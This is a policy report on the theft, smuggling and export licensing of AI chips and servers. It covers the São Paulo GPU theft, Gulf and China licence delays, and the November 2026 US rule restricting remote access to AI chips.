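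TAPA publishes voluntary security standards for warehouses and trucking that cover things such as fences, cameras, locks and tracking. Independent auditors certify the companies that meet them. An owner who had required a certified warehouse for the July 2025 load would have had a good chance of avoiding an unfenced, unattended lot. But certification is weak evidence that a particular driver is honest, and it doesn't help an owner whose broker gives the job to the cheapest carrier.

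Cost is a poor reason to skip these measures, since $10,000 of extra security for the Oakland load would have been less than 0.1% of the load's value.

### The serial number in São Paulo

Two pallets of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards, worth about $470,000, arrived at Guarulhos airport in São Paulo, Brazil, on 20 September 2026, cleared customs on the 24th and went missing the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that the police suspect three airport workers. Two forklift operators allegedly took the pallets out of a warehouse, where a camera filmed them, and a third allegedly helped them get past the electronic controls.

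One of the cards then appeared on OLX, a Brazilian marketplace, for more than $6,000. The seller's photographs showed its serial number, which matched one from the missing shipment. The police therefore have a lead on whoever sold that card, but it is unclear where the rest are.

The match was possible because the seller advertised openly and forgot to cover the number. People who deal in stolen AI servers are more likely to sell privately to a buyer they already know. A list of stolen serial numbers would still help, because someone has to repair, insure, resell or borrow against the servers later. The Shanghai rack in the Megaspeed investigation came to light through a serial number in a loan document. If a stolen server's number appeared in a similar document, an investigator with the list could trace the server to a particular theft, which would be the first public proof of where any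 of these loads went.

After thieves took a shipment of graphics cards from a truck in California in 2021, the manufacturer, EVGA, refused to register the cards or honour their warranties, according to HotHardware's *Buyer Beware*. Buyers could check a card's serial number on the company's website.

A shared register for AI hardware could work in the same way, with manufacturers entering the numbers as soon as an owner reports a theft. It would need numbers for boards, processors and memory as well as servers, since thieves can break a server up for parts. An American data centre that depends on the manufacturer for support would have a strong reason to check the register, but a Chinese buyer of restricted chips would have little reason to, because it cannot expect support whether the chips are stolen or smuggled.

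### What a federal law could add

Stealing from an interstate shipment is already a federal crime, and prosecutors can also charge people who handle the goods afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy* describes such a case, involving a ring alleged to have stolen from commercial shippers. Finding the thieves is harder. ASIS International reports that the Association of American Railroads estimates only one in ten rail cargo thefts leads to an arrest. The association wants higher penalties and a coordinated federal approach.

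Coordination between agencies would probably help more than higher penalties. A load can disappear in one county, change trucks in a second and leave through a port in a third, and each police force may see only a single theft. The Combating Organized Retail Crime Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a centre in the Department of Homeland Security where agencies could share information. The centre could connect thefts in different states that involved the same carrier number, telephone or driver's photograph. It could not have helped with the Oakland load before 13 September, when the truck had already been gone for two weeks.

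## Shipments held up by licences and customs

A lawful shipment of AI chips can be delayed for months because a government has not released it. Even Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are both on good terms with Washington, had to wait for US licences. Chinese companies got US approval to buy Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government was unwilling to let most of the chips into the country.

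### Licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Under the October 2023 licence requirement, the US government blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would be sent on to China. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, which announced a deal with Nvidia. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports a plan for up to 500 megawatts of computing over five years, enough for several hundred thousand chips. The first phase was 18,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

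The US approved the sales in November 2025, about six months after the announcement. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could each buy up to 35,000 chips, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The date of the licence applications does not appear to be public, so the wait for the licences may have been shorter than six months.

Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military edge* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who objected to the approvals, valued them at about $1 billion in total. For 70,000 chips, that is about $14,300 each, less than half the average price Megaspeed paid. Either the estimate is too low or it covers only some of the chips.

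Humain had machines running by the end of August 2026, fifteen months after the deal and nine months after the approval. Its new cloud service used Nvidia's B300 servers, and a second system used AMD's MI355X chips, as Combs (2026) also reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*. Licensing can explain at most the six months between the deal and the approval. Manufacturing, freight and installation took up at least part of the remaining nine.

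| Country | What Washington allowed | What was running by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips, November 2025 | Nvidia and AMD systems at Humain, number not published |
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips, November 2025, then licence-free sales to named companies from July 2026 | Some Nvidia systems, number not published |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips, November 2026 | Too early for deliveries |

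Humain expected about 6,000 more B300 chips from late 2026, but its expansion still depended on US approvals. In Qatar, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips are for data centres that American companies own.

### Nine months without licences in the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of close US partners. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE*, reported that BIS cited the country's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and its cloud division Core42 could now buy AI chips without a licence. So could eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Exporters still need a licence to ship these chips to anyone else there.

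G42 and Core42 will lose their access on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. The rule does not define "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and could not say how G42 might meet it. G42 could easily register a company in an American state, but selling a majority stake to American investors would change who controls it.

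G42's nine-month window is short for a data centre. Humain needed about that long to go from approval to a working service, so chips that G42 orders in the winter could still be in production when its access runs out. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek an extension than to restructure G42 (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

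G42's largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that it is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In late October 2026 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year. The 2025 approval alone could not have filled that space. With eight chips and 14 kilowatts to a server, and 30% more power for cooling, 35,000 chips need:

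35,000 ÷ 8 × 14 kW × 1.3 = about 80,000 kW, or 80 megawatts

The project therefore needed the July rule, or further licences for its American partners. Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company with a smaller system, said in August that its Nvidia machines were already running in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026).

### How two governments could stop an H200

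President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The Commerce Department sent the licence applications to the State, Energy and Defense departments, which had 30 days to comment. The president would make the final decision, according to CNA's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia had told customers it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by then, although Beijing had not yet agreed to any purchases.

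The rule that BIS published in January 2026 limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would have to supply at least 1.2 million to American customers. The sales also could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers, and Chinese buyers needed procedures for screening their own customers.

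Each chip also had to pass an independent test in the United States to "verify its performance and security", according to BIS, as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to cross the Pacific twice on its way to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the government would collect its 25% as a duty when the chip entered the United States. This mattered legally because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

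Reuters' sources put the price of an H200 for Chinese customers at about $27,000, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The duty on a chip declared at that price is:

$27,000 × 0.25 = $6,750

Some reports give the government's share as 15%, which was the arrangement for the weaker H20 in 2025.

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. Some accounts that spring said the two governments disagreed over terms, while others said Beijing was refusing imports. By November, Reuters' sources were blaming Beijing for withholding import approval. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the Reuters report. Chinese officials wanted companies to rely less on American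 technology. In July they had reportedly told the companies that they might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training AI models. The report mentions no seizures by Chinese customs.

The chips could land in Hong Kong without Beijing's import approval because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory from the mainland. But US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so under US law the chips had already reached the country for which they needed a licence. Sending them on to a customer in another country would be a re-export.

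### Approvals and deliveries

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the Commerce Department's licensing data. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the number of chips approved as 879,868. News reports often round this to 900,000 "shipments", but the committee's documents mark many of the largest orders as "not shipped".

| Stage | Chips | Date |
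|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Washington approved | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Nvidia sold to China | About 89,000, if all were H200s at $27,000 | Quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| Large Chinese internet companies obtained | About 10,000 H200s each, for several companies | By November 2026 |

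The US government approved about a quarter of the H200s that companies asked for, and Nvidia's reported sales cover perhaps a tenth of the number approved. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reports $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. At $27,000 per chip, that is about 89,000 chips. The number of H200s could be lower, because Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from other Hopper products.

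The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with these sales. At the same price, 600,000 chips are worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. Earlier sales cannot make up the difference. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute. Nvidia may still own most of the stock or have recorded the sales under another country, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

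On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was under heavy scrutiny over Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive, and Beijing was still blocking most imports, so either could explain the decision.

The shortage made it profitable to get around both governments' restrictions. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s had entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

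### Goods on the move when a rule changes

A new rule can make a shipment unlawful while it is in transit, so BIS often adds a savings clause that lets goods already on their way continue under the old rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Rules* (2024) describes a typical clause. It covered goods that, on a set date, were on the dock for loading, aboard a carrier, or travelling to a port of export, as long as they were filling an actual order.

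The rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and several other countries, has a savings clause for shipments en route. It lasts 30 days and applies only to shipments that meet its conditions. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur had ordered three lots of servers. If the clause follows the earlier wording, it would treat them like this:

| Position on 19 November | Likely result |
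|---|---|
| On a plane to Kuala Lumpur | Can continue, within the 30 days |
| On the loading dock at the airport, against a firm order | Can continue, within the 30 days |
| Still at the server maker's factory | Needs a licence |

A server in a freight forwarder's warehouse is a harder case, because it may be waiting for a flight or for a buyer. The exporter would want a purchase order and a flight booking, both dated before the rule, to show that the server was already on its way.

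The time limit and the need for an actual order make it harder to rush goods out under the old rule. BIS gave companies four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, and Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the last six weeks of that period. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released the text, which left little time to stockpile chips but also little time for honest buyers to apply for licences.

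A savings clause does not cover chips that a company has made but not yet shipped. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and AMD expected to lose about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Both companies had designed these chips for China and could not easily sell them elsewhere.

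### War, weather and air freight

In March 2026, wartime strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centre sites in the UAE. In September the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there. An attack also struck Riyadh's airport in October. The UAE strikes or the airport attack could have delayed a delivery, but the reports do not mention a delayed shipment of AI chips. There also appears to be no public record of bad weather or a shortage of air freight delaying one.

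The Keelung case is better evidence of a customs delay outside China, because the extra inspections prosecutors describe there held up deliveries to customers who had done nothing wrong.

### What a week of delay costs

An order the size of the one in the Keelung case shows what waiting can cost. At the American price of $550,000 each, 130 servers cost:

130 × $550,000 = $71.5 million

If the buyer expects to use them for four years, or 208 weeks, and spreads the cost evenly, each week that they sit idle costs:

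$71,500,000 ÷ 208 = about $344,000

This assumes the buyer has already paid and the servers lose the same amount of value every week, but new hardware usually loses value fastest at the start. If the servers lost 40% of their value in the first year, an idle week in that year would cost $550,000.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the money and the building. At 8% interest, borrowing $71.5 million costs about $110,000 a week. Reserving 1,820 kilowatts at $150 a month each adds about $63,000 a week, whether or not the servers have arrived. An operator that rents out computing power would look at lost income instead. The order contains 1,040 chips, so at an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each chip, a full week would bring in:

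1,040 × 168 × $3 = about $524,000

The operator should not add this to the $344,000, because the rent pays for the servers. It should also subtract the cost of the electricity it saves while they are off.

The true cost of a delay is sometimes much lower. A buyer waiting for a licence has often paid only a deposit, and can rent computing power in the meantime. Hardware can also gain value during a shortage, as the H200 did on the Chinese black market, although a lawful seller cannot get that price.

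### Slow review and allied buyers

Delays affect China and the Gulf differently. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called Nvidia's chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". If he is right, a year's delay helps the United States even if the chips eventually arrive, because they will be a year older. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that even small sales would help China's military and AI industry by making up for the lower quality of Chinese chips. Supporters of the sales, including the White House adviser David Sacks, reply that withholding American chips pushes Huawei to catch up faster.

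The US government wants the UAE and Saudi Arabia to use American chips, so delaying shipments there brings no benefit unless officials use the time to check the buyers. Buyers in friendly countries still need checking, since Company-1 and Megaspeed both made huge purchases in such countries. Officials can refuse a licence to a buyer they doubt far more easily than they can recover servers from China.

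A thorough check need not take six months. The other departments have 30 days to comment, which is about 2% of a server's four-year life, whereas six months is an eighth. For the 130 servers, a 30-day delay costs about $1.5 million and a six-month delay about $8.9 million.

Some licence delays have had little to do with security. In September 2025, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* reported that licence approvals at the US Commerce Department had almost stopped and that tens of thousands of applications were stalled. Current and former officials said export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations. Leaving applications unread delays honest buyers as much as smugglers and does not help identify the smugglers.

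Licences that were approved quickly may not have been reviewed carefully. More than 30% of the chips that Commerce approved for China were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and McGuire questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments to China in six months* (2026).

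For allied buyers, BIS could approve a large order within a fixed time but release it in lots. A buyer with permission for 35,000 chips might receive 5,000 at first, and the next 5,000 once an inspector had confirmed that the first lot was running. An honest buyer would lose little, because it cannot install 35,000 chips at once. A smuggler could divert at most one lot before deliveries stopped. BIS would need enough inspectors to visit promptly, or inspections would delay shipments as licensing does now.

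## The US licensing rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers could previously receive them without a licence. Exporters now also need a licence to ship chips to any foreign country if they know the chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier rules controlled who received the chips, but mostly not who used them over the internet.

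BIS released the 132-page rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that issuing it as an "interim final" rule let the agency skip the usual consultation beforehand. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

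### Why these five countries

BIS already required licences for about 40 countries, and the five additions bring the total to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five added countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS does not set out the evidence for each country.

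The criminal cases involve four of the five countries. Lui's servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, the Janford group tried to use Thailand, and 50 of the Keelung servers went through Indonesia. No comparable case involving Brazil has become public. The graphics cards that disappeared from São Paulo's airport were gaming cards, and the police are treating their disappearance as theft.

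Japan is not on the list, although eight of the Keelung servers allegedly passed through the country. BIS may trust Japan's export controls more than those of the five listed countries. When it reviews a licence for one of the five, it considers how well that country's controls work and how closely its government cooperates with US enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

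BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS will presume approval for the UAE and for two older groups of controlled countries, which include Saudi Arabia. A buyer in Singapore is therefore less assured of approval than one in Saudi Arabia. This difference is hard to justify by the quality of Singapore's institutions, but it is consistent with the known cases, most of which ran through Southeast Asia.

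### The exception for American companies

Exporters can ship to the five countries without a licence when the company that finally receives or uses the chips has its headquarters in the United States, or when its ultimate parent does. They have to report these shipments to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review, each report names the parties and their parents, the destination and any other end users. It also gives the product, its control code and total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

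The report is due on the first business day of the following month. For servers shipped on 1 December 2026, the deadline is 4 January 2027, 34 days later, so the report can help investigators but cannot stop the shipment. The report does not have to list serial numbers, so an inspector would have to get them from the seller.

The exception covers any company with an American headquarters, however small or new. A front company like Janford Realtor in Florida could name itself as the end user of servers in Malaysia. BIS would see the name in the next monthly report and could ask why a property company was using a data centre there, but by then the servers might have left the country. Limiting the exception to companies that BIS has already vetted, as it does for chip designers, would remove this weakness with little burden on the large cloud companies.

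### The United Arab Emirates

BIS kept its July arrangement for the UAE, which exempts only buyers on an approved list from the licence requirement. The list includes G42, Core42, the eight American companies and UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) adds that other UAE companies can apply to join and BIS will look at their compliance record.

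Approved companies are still subject to the new control on data centres. G42, for example, needs a licence to rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule's country groups and national caps. It also ends a control on exporting model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. BIS kept an exception for companies that handle chips to manufacture products.

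An announcement in May 2025 had left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies was still in force.

The new rule gives BIS more discretion than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. That rule gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), or about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them faster than the H100. The new rule sets no cap, so BIS can approve more than the old allocation for Malaysia or refuse every application.

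### Renting more than 12 million TPP

BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models (listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rentals of computing power remained largely unrestricted.

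The November rule requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

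The H100 has the same processing speed as the H200, and so the same rating:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent out 757 H100s, and the 758th takes it over the limit. Newer chips reach the limit sooner:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 950 kilowatts |
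| B300 | About 56,000 | 215 | 27 | 378 kilowatts |

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That allowance was 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or 1,699 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The earlier allowance limited what a company could buy in a year, while the new limit applies to what Chinese companies can use.

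TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that stays below the limit can therefore get far more computing than one that exceeds it. For example, a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit and gets 255,500 chip-days, while one that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it and gets 14,000.

Law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale adds together the access that all restricted companies receive, while Katten advises data centres to track each customer group against the limit. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, their total is 12.7 million TPP, which needs a licence on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's. BIS could settle this in one sentence when it revises the rule.

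### Linked sites, indirect customers and recommendations

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that share work over a network and operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several buildings. BIS also counts indirect access. If a Singaporean start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the exporter needs a licence just as if the Chinese company had rented them.

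The limit also applies after delivery. If a data centre first serves European customers and later rents the same chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission, even though no server has moved. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

BIS makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users of shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must tell BIS who the customer is, how much capacity it gets and what checks the exporter made. A Chinese video app that used the chips to rank clips by day and generate images at night would not qualify. Katten found the exception inconsistent with BIS's introduction to the rule, which gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

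Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must also obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The law firms agree that the 90-day period applies to existing rentals, although Johnson describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales. Datasection's contract with Tencent near Osaka appears to be one of these existing rentals. A data centre without a licence by the deadline will "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes.

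### Whether BIS can regulate rentals

BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. A data centre that challenged the rule could cite the bill and BIS's earlier advice.

BIS can answer that it is still regulating hardware. It has clear authority over the transfer of American-controlled chips within a foreign country, and it defines a new use as such a transfer. The argument is stronger when an exporter makes a new shipment to a data centre knowing who will use the chips than when a foreign company has owned the chips for two years and has not moved them.

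BIS also says that its 2023 requirement already covered rentals in which a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable". Disclosing a past deal could reduce the penalty if BIS is right, but the company may be admitting to something that a court would have found lawful.

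### The checks and records BIS now expects

An exporter that ships AI chips to a foreign data centre must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone in China, Macau or another embargoed country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

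Without this presumption, a licence requirement based on knowledge gives sellers an incentive not to ask questions. Super Micro had several reasons to question Company-1 but could still say it had been deceived. Under the new rule, an exporter that ships without the information loses that defence.

An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that any later switch to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. A data centre that received this notice could hardly claim that it did not know the rule. Katten advises data centres to ban resale in their contracts, reserve the right to audit and suspend customers, and add up each customer group's capacity across linked sites.

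Some operators will struggle to comply. A colocation company rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so it may not know who uses those servers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan says that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. They will have to renegotiate those agreements or lose access to new chips.

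The checks also depend heavily on what the data centre tells the exporter. In the Keelung case, a data centre's project manager allegedly helped to deceive the sellers. An exporter could test the data centre's answers by asking for bank records that show who pays for the capacity. A Singaporean customer funded entirely from Shenzhen, for example, would deserve a closer look.

### One order for a Malaysian data centre

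Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor with no Chinese owner orders 130 B300 servers, the same number as in the Keelung case. Their 1,040 chips have a combined rating of about 58 million TPP.

Before 19 November, the seller had to make sure that the buyer had no parent in China and did not intend to pass the servers on. The seller could then ship them without a licence. If the buyer later rented 30 of the servers to a Chinese online retailer to train a chatbot, it generally did not have to tell BIS.

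Since 19 November, the seller has had to apply for a licence before shipping and ask for details of the data centre's customers. Suppose the Chinese retailer initially wants 20 servers:

20 × 8 × 56,000 = 8.96 million TPP

That is below the limit, so the rental does not trigger the data centre control, although the order still needs a licence because it is going to Malaysia. Six months after delivery, the retailer asks for ten more servers:

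30 × 8 × 56,000 = 13.44 million TPP

The Malaysian company must now get BIS's permission before it agrees. It would need permission even if the ten extra servers were in Kuala Lumpur, provided the two sites were linked.

Other buyers of the same 130 servers in Malaysia would be treated as follows:

| Buyer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company with no restricted customers | No licence | Licence, reviewed case by case |
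| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, normally refused | The same |
| American cloud company with no restricted customers | No licence | No licence, but a monthly report |
| American cloud company renting 30 servers to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence, because of the rental |

The most useful change for the Malaysian company is that an official sees the order while the seller still has the servers. If Company-1 is the Thai firm that Bloomberg named, it would have had to submit its plans before each purchase had Thailand been on the list in 2024. It could have attached its allegedly false leases, so BIS would still have had to verify them.

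### What Malaysia and Singapore are doing

Malaysia controls sensitive exports under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Its permit rule for American AI chips also covers goods that only pass through the country. The Straits Times dates the rule to July 2026, but Malaysia had announced such permits a year earlier.

On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He later limited this to chips under US export controls. The government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers.

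Officials could check the reported chip figures against electricity use. The 1,040 chips in the Johor order need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. If the data centre reported importing them but used only half a megawatt, most of them could not be running there. High electricity use would be weaker evidence that the chips were there, since other machines could account for it.

Malaysia has also told data centre operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies that BIS blacklisted with it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Johari says he has seen no documents showing that data centre tenants re-exported chips, and that his officials will check customs records. He wants Washington to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips into the country. BIS will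 now get that information from licence applications and monthly reports, so it could share it with Malaysia before the servers arrive.

Singapore's government does not appear to have responded publicly to the rule. Its main actions against chip diversion have been to prosecute a fraud case over Dell and Super Micro servers and to inspect Megaspeed jointly with US agents. Neither gives it a routine record of where AI chips in Singapore are running.

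### Inspectors and penalties

The rule gives BIS many more applications to read and sites to visit. Congress gave the agency about $191 million for all its work in the 2024 financial year, a quarter of the value of a single delivery to Megaspeed in November 2025. BIS has usually posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad.

Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Visiting each one twice a year, with a week for every visit and report, would take 110 weeks of work, enough to fully occupy two teams. Many of these sites hold no controlled chips, so BIS could shorten the list by starting with its licence records, but another 62 projects have approval.

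Checking who is using a data centre remotely is also harder than counting its servers, because all the machines can be present and running while a hidden customer uses them from Shanghai. The inspector needs rental contracts, payment records and login records, most of which the operator controls.

The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction, which would be $143 million for 130 servers at $550,000 each. BIS may be unable to collect it from a foreign company with no American assets. Losing access to new chips is probably the greater threat to a data centre, because its equipment is out of date within a few years.

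BIS can also pressure governments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

### Paying people to report smuggling

An employee who manages a data centre's accounts may know more about its users than any inspector. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would pay people for such information.

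Under the bill, someone whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips. It would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass people for reporting lawfully.

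In the Keelung case, for example, the 74 servers that reached China were worth about $23.4 million. If BIS collected the maximum fine of $46.8 million, the reward would be between $4.7 million and $14 million. The two Super Micro managers each earned a bonus of less than $100,000 on the order. A reward that large would have given one of them, Wang, a strong reason to call BIS when he allegedly worked out where the servers were going.

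The reward depends on BIS collecting a fine, which is likely from a large American company but much less likely from a shell company in Hong Kong. A Malaysian or Thai employee could also find it hard to enforce US protection against dismissal. The 60 days could be too long if BIS used all of them, since the first 66 Keelung servers left Taiwan in less than six weeks. Even so, the bill would cost taxpayers little, because fines would pay for the rewards.

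### The cost to honest buyers

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This is a worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Other analysts expect less damage. Kenanga, an investment bank, points out that the builders it follows work mostly for American cloud companies, which are exempt from the country licence.

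That exemption moves much of the cost onto Malaysian companies. If the Johor buyer has paid for its 130 servers, each week of waiting costs it about $344,000, while a nearby American competitor can take delivery at once. BIS has some reason to treat them differently, because it can fine an American parent company and summon its executives. But the Malaysian company may be just as honest. BIS would reduce the disadvantage by giving it a decision within 30 days and by approving its later orders faster once inspectors have found the servers from the first order running.

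### Moving the trade elsewhere

Smugglers can respond by ordering through a country that is not on the list. A pass-through company in Japan with no Chinese parent can still buy servers for its own use without a licence. BIS can add countries, but only after it notices the new route. Moving still takes effort, because smugglers need a local company with a believable business, a data centre to show inspectors and a seller willing to trust a new customer.

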